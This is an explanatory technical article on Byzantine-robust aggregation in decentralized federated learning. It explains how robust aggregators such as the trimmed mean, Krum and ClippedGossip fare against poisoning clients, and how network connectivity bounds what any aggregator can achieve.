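# Byzantine-robust aggregation in decentralized federated learning: why low communication cost is hard to combine with robustness, and where existing aggregators fail

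## Background: training without a server when some participants may be malicious

In decentralized federated learning (DFL), several computers train one machine-learning model together without a central server, while each keeps its own data. The participants, or clients, send their models directly to their neighbors in a network, and each client mixes the models it receives into its own. Some clients may be faulty or hostile. A Byzantine-robust aggregator is a mixing rule that limits the effect of a minority of bad models on the result. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where a machine with a Byzantine failure can behave in any way, including deliberate sabotage.

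### From a server to a network of neighbors

Federated learning originally used a server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for phones, which hold data that is useful for training but often too private or too large to upload. The model is a list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on a batch of examples. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random share of the clients. Each client trains it further on local data and returns the result. The server averages these results, weighting each by the client's number of training examples, and the next round starts from that average. Google has used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and WeBank, a Chinese bank, has used it for credit risk, according to *FLTrust*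 (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020).

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for doing without the server. If it crashes, training stops for everybody. Every model has to pass through it, so it becomes a bottleneck as the number of clients grows. The clients must also trust it, since it can change their models as it likes. The bottleneck can be severe. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that on networks with low bandwidth or high latency, training without a central node ran up to ten times as fast as a well-optimized version with one. In some settings a central server isn't possible, because devices such as sensors can only communicate with other devices nearby.

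A round of DFL still consists of training and combining, but now every client does both. Client *i* trains its model on its own data, sends the result to all its neighbors and receives theirs. It then computes

$$w_i^{t+1} = \alpha\, w_i^{t+1/2} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AGG}\{w_j^{t+1/2} : j \in \mathcal{N}_i\}$$

Here $w_i^{t+1/2}$ is the client's own model after local training in round *t*, $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of its neighbors, and AGG is the aggregator. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the client relies on its own model. At α = 1 the client trains alone; Fang and colleagues use 0.5 by default. Training ends with one final model per client and no global model.

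If AGG is a plain weighted average, the method is called gossip averaging. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) has two neighbors give each other's models the weight 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the larger of their two neighbor counts, and each client keeps the remaining weight for its own model. Suppose three clients in a row, A–B–C, hold the values 0, 0 and 3 and skip the training step. Each link has weight 1/3, so the clients hold 0, 1 and 2 after one round, and 1/3, 1 and 5/3 after two. These values are approaching 1, the average of the starting values. Honest clients are in consensus when they hold nearly the same model. Gossip averaging always reaches consensus on a connected network without attackers, but it takes time. In this example, C's value does not affect A until the second round, whereas with a server it would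 do so in the first.

Now suppose C cheats and sends 3 in every round, whatever it receives. A and B drift upward until both hold 3.

### What a malicious client can do

C is a mild case of a Byzantine client compared with what is usually assumed. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) assumes that Byzantine clients can send arbitrary messages, collude, and know the data, the algorithm and the models of all honest clients. A Byzantine client may also send a different model to each of its neighbors. It cannot change an honest client's state or tamper with messages between two honest clients. Fang and colleagues also assume that it cannot change the network itself. Assuming that attackers know this much is deliberately pessimistic, because a defense that works only while attackers are unaware of it is of little use.

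Attacks on training are called poisoning. In data poisoning, a malicious client corrupts its training data and then follows the protocol. The simplest example is label flipping, which changes the labels but not the images. In model poisoning, the client alters the model that it sends. Model poisoning is the broader category because, as Cao and colleagues point out, an attacker can reproduce any data poisoning attack by training on the poisoned data and sending the resulting model.

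Attackers may also want either to make the model's predictions wrong in general (an untargeted attack) or to get chosen outputs for chosen inputs while everything else looks normal (a targeted attack). A backdoor is a targeted attack in which a trigger hidden in the input causes the error. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed-limit sign. A successful backdoor barely changes ordinary test error, so experimenters separately measure how often the trigger works.

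### The classic server rules

Six aggregators come up often. Researchers designed them for a server that receives updates from every client. A DFL client can instead run them on its neighbors' models, but they give it much less protection.

- The mean adds up the models and divides by their number, sometimes with weights. It offers no protection at all: Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine client can make any fixed weighted sum come out as any vector it likes.
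- The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and picks the middle one of the values received. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved error bounds for it in training with a server.
- The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but it discards a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values and averages the rest. That share has to be at least as large as the share of malicious clients, which must stay below one half.
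- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the models, so it treats a model as one vector and not as a list of separate numbers. It withstands the corruption of anything less than half of the total weight, and Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built a server-based method on it.
- Krum gives each of *n* models a score, the sum of its squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 models nearest to it, where *f* is the largest number of malicious clients it should tolerate, and outputs the one model with the lowest score. Its guarantee needs *n* > 2*f* + 2, and the intuition, according to *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), is that even a malicious winner must resemble other models, some of them probably honest, which limits the harm.
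- FLTrust has the server train on a small clean dataset of its own and weight each client's update by how well its direction agrees with the server's, with a weight of zero for any update that points the opposite way. It also rescales every update to the length of the server's, and a DFL client, which has no clean dataset, has to use its own model as the reference.

Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, an extension of Krum that uses more than one of the received models. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

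For example, a client whose model is a single number might receive 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 from its five neighbors, the last of whom is malicious. The mean is 20.8. The median is 1.0, and so is the geometric median, which is the same as the median in one dimension. The trimmed mean, with one value dropped from each end, is 1.03. Krum with *f* = 1 scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest other values. Both 1.0s score 0.01, the 0.9 and the 1.1 score 0.02, and the 100 scores about 19,600, so Krum outputs 1.0, the value with the lowest score. FLTrust also gives 1.0 if the client's own value is 1.0, because it shrinks the 100 to that length.

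With α = 0.5 and an own value of 1.0, a client that uses the mean ends the round at 10.9. In the next round it passes the error on to neighbors who may have no link to the attacker. An attacker that knows the other four values can also send a less extreme value, such as 11, to bring the mean to exactly 3. *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) notes that one Byzantine neighbor is also enough to make a weighted average arbitrary in DFL.

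The attacker can still shift the trimmed mean. The four honest values average 1.0, but the trimmed mean is 1.03 because it discards the honest 0.9 along with the 100. The result would also be 1.03 if the attacker had sent a plausible 1.1. A robust rule removes the benefit of sending extreme values, but an attacker can still shift the result slightly in every round and every parameter.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable even with a server. Yin and colleagues considered *m* clients with *n* examples each, a fraction *q* of them Byzantine, and proved that for strongly convex problems (roughly, those with a single bowl-shaped minimum) no algorithm can reduce the error in the learned parameters below the order of *q*/√*n* + 1/√(*nm*). If the malicious fraction stays the same, adding clients shrinks only the second term.

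### Different data, and the client that comes off worst

Most of these rules need the honest values to be close together and the bad ones far away, as they were in the example. But real clients hold non-IID data, meaning data whose distribution differs from client to client. Fang and colleagues imitate this by giving each client about 80% of its examples from one class, and in a harsher test each client sees only three of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals. Honest models then differ more from one another, which makes it easier to mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker, or an attacker for an honest client. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez and Falkouskaya, 2025) accordingly lists non-IID data among the factors that make poisoning worse.

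DFL produces many final models, so evaluating it requires a way to grade them together. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) sets the demanding standard that every honest client should end up where it would have been without attackers. Fang and colleagues take their main measure from that work. It is worst-client test error, the highest test error among the final models of honest clients. An average can hide one client's failure. Suppose that 15 of 16 honest clients misclassify 10% of test images and the last one misclassifies 90%, which on ten digits is no better than guessing. The average error is 15%, which looks like mild degradation even though one client has a useless model. This is a realistic concern in DFL because the number of malicious neighbors varies from client to client, and a client can have many of them even when attackers are rare overall.

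On MNIST, with 4 of 20 clients malicious, Fang and colleagues found that an attack designed against the trimmed mean raised its worst-client error from 0.11 to 0.81. When clients trained alone, the worst-client error was 0.29, so at least one honest client had a far higher error under the trimmed mean than it would have had alone. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) averages the error over honest clients, so its figures are not directly comparable with these.

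Consensus can be measured by how far the honest clients' final models lie from their average, but this distance cannot replace either of the other measures. A small distance is a good sign if the models are accurate, but it can also mean that the honest clients have all settled on the same bad model, as A and B did when C kept sending 3.

### The price of a round

In each round, every client sends its model, which consists of *d* numbers, to each of its neighbors. A client with *k* neighbors therefore sends *kd* numbers per round and receives as many. The default network used by Fang and colleagues has 20 clients with ten neighbors each. If the model has one million parameters at four bytes each, or 4 MB, each client uploads 40 MB per round. At 1 MB per second, which McMahan and colleagues treated as the typical upper limit for a phone, this takes 40 seconds, compared with four seconds to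 send the model once to a server. The whole network carries 200 model transfers per round, while a server working with all 20 clients would need 40 (20 out and 20 back). DFL therefore reduces the load on the busiest machine but increases total traffic on a network this dense.

The links between clients can also be poor. Rangwala and colleagues describe a power utility that trains a fault detector across its substations, most of which use metered cellular connections of a few megabits per second. Such a utility could let its clients train longer between exchanges. McMahan and colleagues did this in a setting with a server and cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The utility could also send less data within each round, either by giving each client fewer neighbors or by making each message shorter than *d* numbers.

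Sparse links and compressed messages both work well enough when all clients are honest. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, proved that DFL with compressed messages converges without attackers. He et al. proved robustness for networks in which many pairs of clients cannot talk to each other, under conditions on how well the honest clients connect, but their clients exchange full models. Several schemes combine robustness with compression on a server, but Rangwala et al. observe that these schemes depend on a view of all the clients, which no single DFL client has. The difficulty is combining robustness with both sparse links and small messages.

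## What a server's aggregator assumes and a client lacks

A server that runs the trimmed mean or Krum receives updates from every client, all starting from the same model. It needs an honest majority only among the clients as a whole, and it can use a single upper limit on the number of attackers. At the end of the round, it sends every client the same result. The guarantees for the server rules depend on these conditions, and a client in DFL has none of them.

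### A majority in every neighborhood

A client sees only its neighbors' models. If it has ten neighbors in a network of 100, it aggregates eleven models, including its own, and learns nothing directly about the other 89 clients. The share of Byzantine clients in the whole network is therefore a poor guide to what any one client faces. He et al. call that share irrelevant. In their analysis, the harm depends on the weight that honest clients give to their links with Byzantine neighbors, so one attacker linked to everybody can do more harm than many attackers at the edge of the network. An attacker can try to raise its weight by claiming to have few neighbors, because gossip averaging gives more weight to links between clients with few neighbors. The gain is limited because the larger of the two neighbor counts sets the weight, so a link to an honest client with ten neighbors cannot weigh more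 than 1/11.

A server can rely on a single honest majority, but in DFL every neighborhood needs its own. Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and that each client has ten random neighbors. For a server, 20% is comfortably below one half. An honest client draws its ten neighbors from 99 others, 20 of them Byzantine, so the hypergeometric formula gives the probability that exactly *k* neighbors are Byzantine:

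$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{79}{10-k}}{\binom{99}{10}}$$

An honest client has about two Byzantine neighbors on average, but the probability is 2.24% for five, 0.37% for six and 0.04% for seven or more, which adds up to about 2.7%. About two of the 80 honest clients can therefore be expected to have a neighborhood that is at least half Byzantine. A client that counts its own model as an eleventh vote loses its honest majority only when at least six neighbors are Byzantine, which happens to about one client in every three such networks. With 20 neighbors each, the chance that at least half are Byzantine falls to 0.07%, but every client has to send twice as many models.

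Too many Byzantine neighbors around one client can be enough to make training fail for every client. He et al. connected five honest clients in a ring, gave them data from the same distribution, and attached two Byzantine clients to each. Every honest client then had three honest models (its own and two neighbors') and two Byzantine ones, and the trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack. When an eleventh Byzantine client was added, giving one honest client three Byzantine neighbors, training with either rule always failed across the whole ring.

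Clients could instead draw new neighbors in every round. This spreads the risk of a bad neighborhood across clients, but each client then faces that risk in every round. Over 200 rounds with the numbers above, an honest client would draw a neighborhood that is at least half Byzantine about five times on average. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, therefore plan for the worst draw that any honest client is likely to get during training. In one of their settings, 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine and each client draws 15 others per round for 200 rounds. The average draw contains 1.5 attackers, but the aggregator must tolerate 7 bad models out of 16. With more than 10 attackers, the worst draw would exceed one half and robust rules would fail.

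All of this assumes that attackers sit at random places in the network. Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024), in *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested other placements on a network of 128 clients in which a few hubs have most of the links. With Krum, accuracy on MNIST was 95% without attackers and 87% when a random 30% of clients were Byzantine. When the best-connected 25% were Byzantine, it fell to 5%, and the geometric median reached only 15%. These attackers only sent random numbers, so their position caused the damage.

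### Models that start apart

Robustness guarantees usually bound an aggregator's error relative to the spread of the honest inputs. El Mrini and colleagues use a version in which the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest inputs, where the constant κ depends on the rule. At a server this variance stays fairly small, because the server has just sent everyone the same model and the updates differ only by one round of local training. In DFL nothing resets the models, so differences from earlier rounds remain and the same κ permits a larger error. If the honest models lie ten times as far apart, the output may be ten times as far from their average.

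Clients can reduce the spread by exchanging models several times between training steps, whereas a server removes all disagreement in a single step. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) points out that when attackers are present, the bias accumulates from one exchange to the next.

Some server rules may not bring the clients together at all. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, compare a client's output with a weighted average of its own model and those of its honest neighbors. They express the largest possible error as a multiple ρ of the distance from this average to the most distant honest model in it. At ρ = 0 the output is exact, and at ρ = 1 it can be as far off as the most extreme honest model. They proved that honest clients stay close to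 consensus if

$$\rho < \frac{\lambda}{8\sqrt{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of honest clients and λ, at most 1, measures how well the network mixes. For 20 honest clients who can all talk to each other, the limit is 0.028. The trimmed mean can meet it if the Byzantine share is small enough, since its ρ shrinks along with that share. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum always have a ρ above 1. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so missing it does not prove that a rule fails. But all three also did badly when Wu and colleagues ran them on a well-connected network of ten honest and two Byzantine clients.

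### Different messages for different neighbors

A server sends the same result to every client, so an attacker can mislead the clients only by misleading the server. A Byzantine client in DFL can also keep its neighbors from agreeing by sending them different values. Suppose A and B are honest and hold 0 and 1, C is Byzantine, all three can communicate with each other, and each honest client takes the median of the three values. C sends 0 to A and 1 to B. A computes the median of 0, 1 and 0 and stays at 0, while B computes the median of 0, 1 and 1 and stays at 1. C can repeat this indefinitely. If C had to send A and B the same number, they would compute the same median and agree after one round, whatever the number was.

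Some protocols force an attacker to send every client the same model. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) uses one called reliable broadcast, in which clients tell each other what they received and accept a model only if enough of them report the same version. If an attacker sends out several versions, none are accepted. All honest clients then aggregate the same set of models and get the same result, much as they would with a server. The accepted set also has an honest majority if at most *F* of the *N* clients are attackers and *N* is at least 3*F* + 1. For example, with 33 attackers among 100 clients, at most 33 of 67 accepted models are bad.

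This restores several of the failed assumptions at once, but the clients have to run a consensus protocol in every round of training and need a network in which they can check with one another. He et al. note that secure broadcast is unavailable when many pairs of clients have no direct link, and such networks are one of the main reasons to use DFL.

### How many attackers to expect

The trimmed mean must be given the share of values to discard, and Krum must be given the number *f* of attackers to tolerate. A server can use one estimate for the whole system, but in DFL the right number differs from client to client, and no client knows its own.

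A client that doesn't know how many of its neighbors are Byzantine can assume a high number. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves, for training with a server, that an aggregator built to tolerate a certain number of attackers keeps its guarantee when there are fewer. But a small neighborhood limits how many attackers an aggregator can tolerate. Krum needs more than 2*f* + 2 models to tolerate *f* attackers, so a client with eleven models can set *f* to 4 at most, and in the example above about two honest clients have five or more Byzantine neighbors. Assuming a high number also discards honest values. A trimmed mean set to tolerate four attackers drops the four largest and four smallest of the eleven values of each parameter. A typical client in the example has two Byzantine neighbors, so at least six of the eight values it drops are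 honest.

Earlier proofs for the trimmed mean in DFL avoided the problem by assuming very dense networks. According to He and colleagues, these proofs require every honest client to have at least 2*b* + 1 neighbors, where *b* is the largest possible number of Byzantine clients in the *whole* network. With up to 20 attackers among 100 clients, each honest client would need at least 41 neighbors instead of ten.

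### Discarding outliers discards honest information

The honest values that a cautious setting discards are often not redundant when data is non-IID, because the client with unusual data is the one that has something new to contribute. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) observe in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* that removing outliers can then make the trained model worse. At a server, information discarded in one round may get through in another. In DFL, it may have only one route to the other side of the network, and it never arrives if the client on that route treats it as an outlier.

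Wu and colleagues give an example with six honest clients and no attackers. Three clients hold the value *z*₁ and three hold *z*₂, and each value is already the best fit to its holder's data, so local training changes nothing. Each client exchanges values with the two others on its own side and with two of the three on the opposite side. Counting its own, it has three copies of its side's value and two of the other side's. The median of these five values is its own side's value, so no client's value changes in this round or any later one. If each client took the plain average instead, the gap between the two sides would shrink to a fifth in one round. Wu and colleagues note that the geometric median and Krum can get stuck in the same way.

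In 2022 He and colleagues tested this with real training, again without any attackers. They joined two cliques (fully connected groups) of ten clients each by a single link, like continents with dense networks of their own connected by an undersea cable. The clients in one clique had only the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and those in the other had only 5 to 9, so each clique needed models from the other to learn all ten digits. With the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the UBAR filter (then called MOZI), the average model of the first clique stayed at about 50% accuracy, as expected of a model that knows only five of the ten digits. Only one client in that clique received a model from the other side, and that model was a single outlier among eleven.

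The three rules reached good accuracy when both cliques had all ten digits. Plain gossip averaging and ClippedGossip, He and colleagues' own method, also worked when the digits were split between the cliques. ClippedGossip shortens large differences rather than discarding models.

One of two partial remedies they also tried was bucketing, a technique from server-based training. It puts the received models into random groups and passes each group's average to the aggregator, which dilutes unusual models before aggregation. With groups of two, bucketing lifted the trimmed mean above 50%, though still short of ClippedGossip. The geometric median gained only about one percentage point, and UBAR hardly changed. The median shows why the gain can be so small. If ten of eleven models are at 0 and one is at 1, pairing them gives six groups, five of which still average 0, so the median stays at 0.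 Bucketing also mixes bad models with good ones, so three attackers among eleven models can contaminate three of the six groups, leaving no honest majority.

The other remedy was a second, random link between the cliques. This nearly doubled the network's spectral gap, a measure of how fast gossip averaging mixes, from 0.0154 to 0.0286. Plain averaging and ClippedGossip converged faster, but the other three rules stayed at 50% because they can discard a second outlier as easily as the first. With bucketing and the extra link together, all the rules exceeded 50%, which is modest progress given that no nodes were malicious in this experiment.

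Splitting the digits is an extreme case of non-IID data, but He and colleagues found a related failure on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, even when both cliques had the same mix of classes. With the geometric median and the trimmed mean, averaging the models within each clique gave over 80% accuracy, but averaging the models of all 20 clients gave less than 30%. Each clique had found a good solution, but the two solutions were too different to average into an accurate model.

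### Averaging models or averaging differences

Suppose an aggregator could identify every Byzantine model and return the exact average of the models of a client and its honest neighbors. Wu and colleagues showed that the clients would still generally end up with the wrong model if some pairs of them had no link.

Three honest clients are again connected in a row, A–B–C, with the values 0, 0 and 3. Each client averages its own value with its neighbors' values, so A and C average two values and B averages three. If they repeat this, they all converge to 6/7, although the true average is 1. B has more neighbors, so its starting value counts for 3/7 of the result, while A's and C's count for 2/7 each. The distortion grows as the clients' numbers of neighbors become more unequal. If a hub is linked to nine clients that have no other links, its starting value counts for 36% of the result instead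 of 10%. In training, the clients therefore minimize a weighted sum of their errors in which the data of well-connected clients count for more, and further training does not correct this.

Gossip averaging avoids this bias because the two ends of a link use the same weight. The weights that a client gives to models, including its own, then add up to one, and so do the weights that its own model receives from all clients, including itself. Such a table of weights is called doubly stochastic. Robust rules generally guarantee only that the weights a client gives add up to one, as *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) also finds. Of the eight rules that Wu and colleagues compared, only ClippedGossip (under an earlier name) and their own filter have doubly stochastic weights. Without attackers, clients can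 correct unequal weights by exchanging extra information, but Wu and colleagues warn that this makes attacks harder to defend against.

Gaucher and colleagues get around the problem by aggregating something else. Client *i* first subtracts each neighbor's model from its own and then applies a robust rule *F* to these differences:

$$x_i^{+} = x_i - \eta\, F\big((w_{ij},\; x_i - x_j)_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}\big)$$

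Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link and η is a step size. If *F* is a plain weighted sum, this is gossip averaging. In the row 0, 0, 3, the total is then still 3 after the first round, because B gains exactly what C loses. The difference B computes on their link is the negative of the one C computes, so the two cancel in the sum over all clients.

A robust *F* shortens or drops large differences, and it may do so at only one end of a link. The cancellation is then no longer exact, but Gaucher and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Let *b* be the total weight of Byzantine neighbors that the rule allows for, and let ρ now be a constant that describes the quality of *F*. One step then shifts the honest average by a squared distance of at most 2ρ*b*η times the variance of the honest models. This holds as long as 2ρ*b* does not exceed the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph, which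 is small when the network of honest clients nearly splits in two. The bias goes to zero as *b* does. In the example, averaging the models themselves gave 6/7 even though there were no attackers and the rule allowed for none.

### What to require of an aggregator

A proof that an aggregator is robust needs a definition of where a good output may lie. Cambus and colleagues compare several such definitions for training with a server. The classic one, convex validity, requires the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest models. For single numbers, this is the range from the smallest to the largest honest value. Guaranteeing convex validity with *d* parameters and *t* attackers requires more than (*d* + 1)*t* clients, so a model with a million parameters would need over a million clients to withstand one attacker.

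Cambus and colleagues replace the hull with the smallest ball that contains all the honest models. Requiring the output to lie inside this ball can still take a number of clients that grows with the number of parameters. But an honest majority is enough if the output may lie up to *c* times the ball's radius from its center, for some constant *c*. The output is then at most *c* + 1 times the radius from the honest average. The paper gives a rule with *c* below √2 and proves constant factors for existing rules, including the geometric median.

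In DFL, conditions of this kind ask for too little. In the example with six clients, the median always returns a value that an honest client holds. That satisfies even convex validity, and still neither side learns anything from the other. Gaucher and colleagues instead set a requirement for all honest clients together. After a round of communication, their models must on average be strictly closer to the original honest average $\bar{x}$ than before:

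$$\sum_{i} \lVert x_i^{+} - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \;\le\; r \sum_{i} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2, \qquad r < 1$$

In the six-client example, the median has *r* = 1 and fails the condition, whereas plain averaging has *r* = 0.04. Consensus on a wrong value also fails unless it brings the clients closer to the right one. The condition covers only one round, and repeating the round may not bring further improvement because attackers can move the honest average each time.

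No client can check this requirement on its own, so Gaucher and colleagues also give a condition on the rule *F* that each client applies. The squared distance between *F*'s output and the weighted sum of the honest differences must be at most ρ*b* times the weighted sum of those differences' squared lengths. If a client already agrees with all its honest neighbors, those lengths are zero, and *F* has to ignore the attackers. Whether such an *F* also achieves *r* < 1 depends on how well the honest clients are connected, and on some networks no aggregator can achieve it.

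## How the network limits every aggregator

On some networks, every aggregator fails. This happens, for example, when an attacker is on the only route between two groups of honest clients. In the row A–B–C, if B is Byzantine, A and C receive information about each other only through B, which can send each of them anything. He and colleagues therefore require the honest subgraph (the network without the Byzantine clients and their links) to be connected, but they also proved that connectivity is not enough.

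### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose two cliques, A and B, each have *n* honest clients. Every client holds the number 0 or 1, and the honest clients want to agree on the average of their numbers. A single link joins the two cliques. One Byzantine client is linked to both cliques and pretends to belong to a third clique of *n* clients. It invents the other members, simulates the messages they would exchange, and sends A and B exactly what an honest client in its position would send.

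In World 1, every client in A and B holds 0 and the invented clique holds 1, so the honest average is 0. In World 2, A holds 0, B holds 1 and the invented clique holds 0, so the honest average is 0.5.

The clients in clique A receive the same messages in both worlds. One of the clique's two outside links leads to a clique of zeros and the other to a clique of ones, and all the clients behind both links appear to follow the algorithm. A's clients cannot tell which of the two cliques is real, so they finish with the same value in both worlds. The correct value is 0 in one world and 0.5 in the other, so their result is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because the attacker can keep imitating clients that follow the algorithm for as long as it runs.

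As the cliques grow, the error stays the same and the attacker's share of the links approaches zero. With *n* = 100, the honest clients have 9,901 links among themselves and the attacker has two, or 0.02% of the total.

Clique A could expose the invented clients if all clients signed their messages and had a list of all genuine participants. He et al. set this option aside because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of clients, and because clients that know only their neighbors have no such list.

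### Counting links instead of attackers

One attacker out of 201 clients was enough here, which is why He and colleagues use link weights instead of the number of attackers. For each honest client, they add up the weights of its links to Byzantine neighbors, then take the largest sum. Gaucher and colleagues do the same and call the result *b*. If every link has weight 1, *b* is the largest number of Byzantine neighbors any honest client has.

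A Byzantine client can send a different message along each link, so one attacker with ten links can do everything that ten colluding attackers with one link each could do to the same neighbors. The number of links each attacker has therefore matters as well as the number of attackers, except with a server, where each client has only one channel, and on a complete network with equal weights, where every pair of clients has a link.

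But *b* alone cannot explain the failure in the two-world example. The honest client next to the attacker seems very safe, with about 100 honest neighbors and one Byzantine neighbor. The failure occurs because the honest connection between A and B is as weak as the attacker's. A limit therefore also needs a number that measures how well the honest clients connect with each other.

### Algebraic connectivity and the spectral gap

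That number comes from the network's Laplacian matrix. The Laplacian has a row and a column for each client. The diagonal entry for a client is the total weight of its links, the entry for two neighbors is minus the weight of their link, and all other entries are zero. For the row A–B–C with unit weights it is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying *L* by the clients' values gives each client the sum of its differences from its neighbors. For the values 0, 0 and 3, the result is 0, −3 and 3. Subtracting one third of this from the original values gives 0, 1 and 2, the same values as after the first round of gossip averaging in the background section.

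The smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always 0, because the differences vanish when all clients agree. The second-smallest, μ₂, is the algebraic connectivity. It equals

$$\mu_2 = \min_{x \neq 0,\ \sum_i x_i = 0} \; \frac{\sum_{\text{links } ij} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

so it is small if the clients can disagree strongly while few neighbors notice. In the two-world example, let all of A hold 1 and all of B hold −1. Only the link between the cliques then joins clients that disagree. It contributes 4 to the numerator, and the denominator is 2*n*, so μ₂ is at most 2/*n*, or 0.02 for cliques of 100. If all 200 honest clients had links to each other, μ₂ would be 200.

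Without attackers, each gossip step with step size η multiplies the squared distance from consensus by at most 1 − ημ₂. The step size should not exceed 1/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue, so the speed of convergence depends on the spectral gap, γ = μ₂/μ_max. The gap is 1 on a complete network with equal weights and close to 0 on a network that is nearly disconnected. For the row A–B–C, whose eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, it is 1/3. He et al. define γ slightly differently, from the table of averaging weights, but their version has the same range and meaning.

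They also tested whether the spectral gap γ and the Byzantine weight δ together predict the damage from an attack. They attacked networks with different values of each and measured how far the honest clients ended up from the correct average. For their own ClippedGossip, this error grew almost in proportion to δ/γ², but neither δ nor 1/γ² alone predicted it. The trimmed mean and the median had large errors even when δ was small and γ was large.

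All of these quantities refer to the honest subgraph, so no client can compute them. The same network can have a high μ₂ if the attackers are spread out and a μ₂ of zero if they occupy the bridges.

### The limit at 2*b* = μ₂

Gaucher and colleagues used the two-world idea to derive a threshold. They considered guarantees that depend on a network only through μ₂ and *b*, and they required a round of communication to bring the honest models strictly closer, on average, to the original honest average. No algorithm can have such a guarantee if 2*b* ≥ μ₂, because every algorithm makes no progress on some network with those values.

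The proof uses three cliques of *m* clients each. Every client also has *k* neighbors in each of the other two cliques, and all links have weight 1. One whole clique is Byzantine, but the honest clients don't know which one. Each honest client then has *k* Byzantine neighbors, so *b* = *k*, and μ₂ for the two honest cliques is 2*k*.

Suppose the clients in clique 1 hold the value *x* and receive *x* from clique 2 and *y* from clique 3. If clique 3 is Byzantine, all honest clients already agree, so their error is zero and they must keep it there. Clique 1 must therefore stay at *x*. It must also stay at *x* if clique 2 is Byzantine, because it receives the same messages in both cases.

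Now let cliques 1 and 2 be honest and hold *x* and *y*. Clique 3 sends *x* to clique 1 and *y* to clique 2. Each honest clique receives its own value from clique 3 and a different value from the other honest clique, so neither can move toward the other.

Adding honest neighbors does not help. With *m* = 100 and *k* = 2, each honest client still has the same problem, even though it has 101 honest neighbors and only two Byzantine ones.

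On a complete network with unit weights, μ₂ equals the number of honest clients and *b* equals the number of Byzantine clients. The condition 2*b* < μ₂ then requires more than twice as many honest clients as Byzantine ones, so fewer than one third of all clients may be Byzantine. Lamport, Shostak and Pease established this classical limit in 1982. A server can tolerate any Byzantine fraction below one half, but the limit is lower in DFL because attackers can also send different messages to different clients.

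With 16 honest clients on a complete network, μ₂ = 16, and up to seven Byzantine neighbors are below the limit. An eighth would make the Byzantine share exactly one third. If the same 16 clients form a ring,

$$\mu_2 = 2 - 2\cos(2\pi/16) \approx 0.15$$

and even one Byzantine neighbor is far above the limit, since 2*b* would be 2.

Such a ring can still withstand some attacks. Gaucher and colleagues stress that their theorem rules out a looser guarantee in terms of μ₂ and *b*, but that a proof based on some other property of the network might allow more attackers on particular networks. In the previous section's ring of five honest clients, μ₂ was 1.38 and each client had two Byzantine neighbors, so 2*b* was almost three times μ₂, yet the trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack. Those clients had identically distributed data and faced one set of attacks, which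 is much easier than the worst case a guarantee must cover.

### How close the existing rules come

Gaucher and colleagues call their method of aggregating differences between models robust gossip, and the constant ρ describes the quality of the rule that a client uses. One step multiplies the average squared distance from the original honest average by at most

$$1 - \eta(\mu_2 - 2\rho b)$$

so the clients make progress whenever 2ρ*b* < μ₂. A rule with ρ = 1 would reach the limit exactly, and it follows from the theorem that no rule can have a lower ρ.

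They analyze two practical rules. With unit weights, GTS (geometric trimmed sum) discards the *b* longest differences and adds up the rest. CS+, a clipped sum, keeps every difference but shortens the longest ones to the length of the 2*b*-th longest. GTS has ρ = 4, so its guarantee holds when 8*b* < μ₂, and CS+ has ρ = 2, so its guarantee holds when 4*b* < μ₂.

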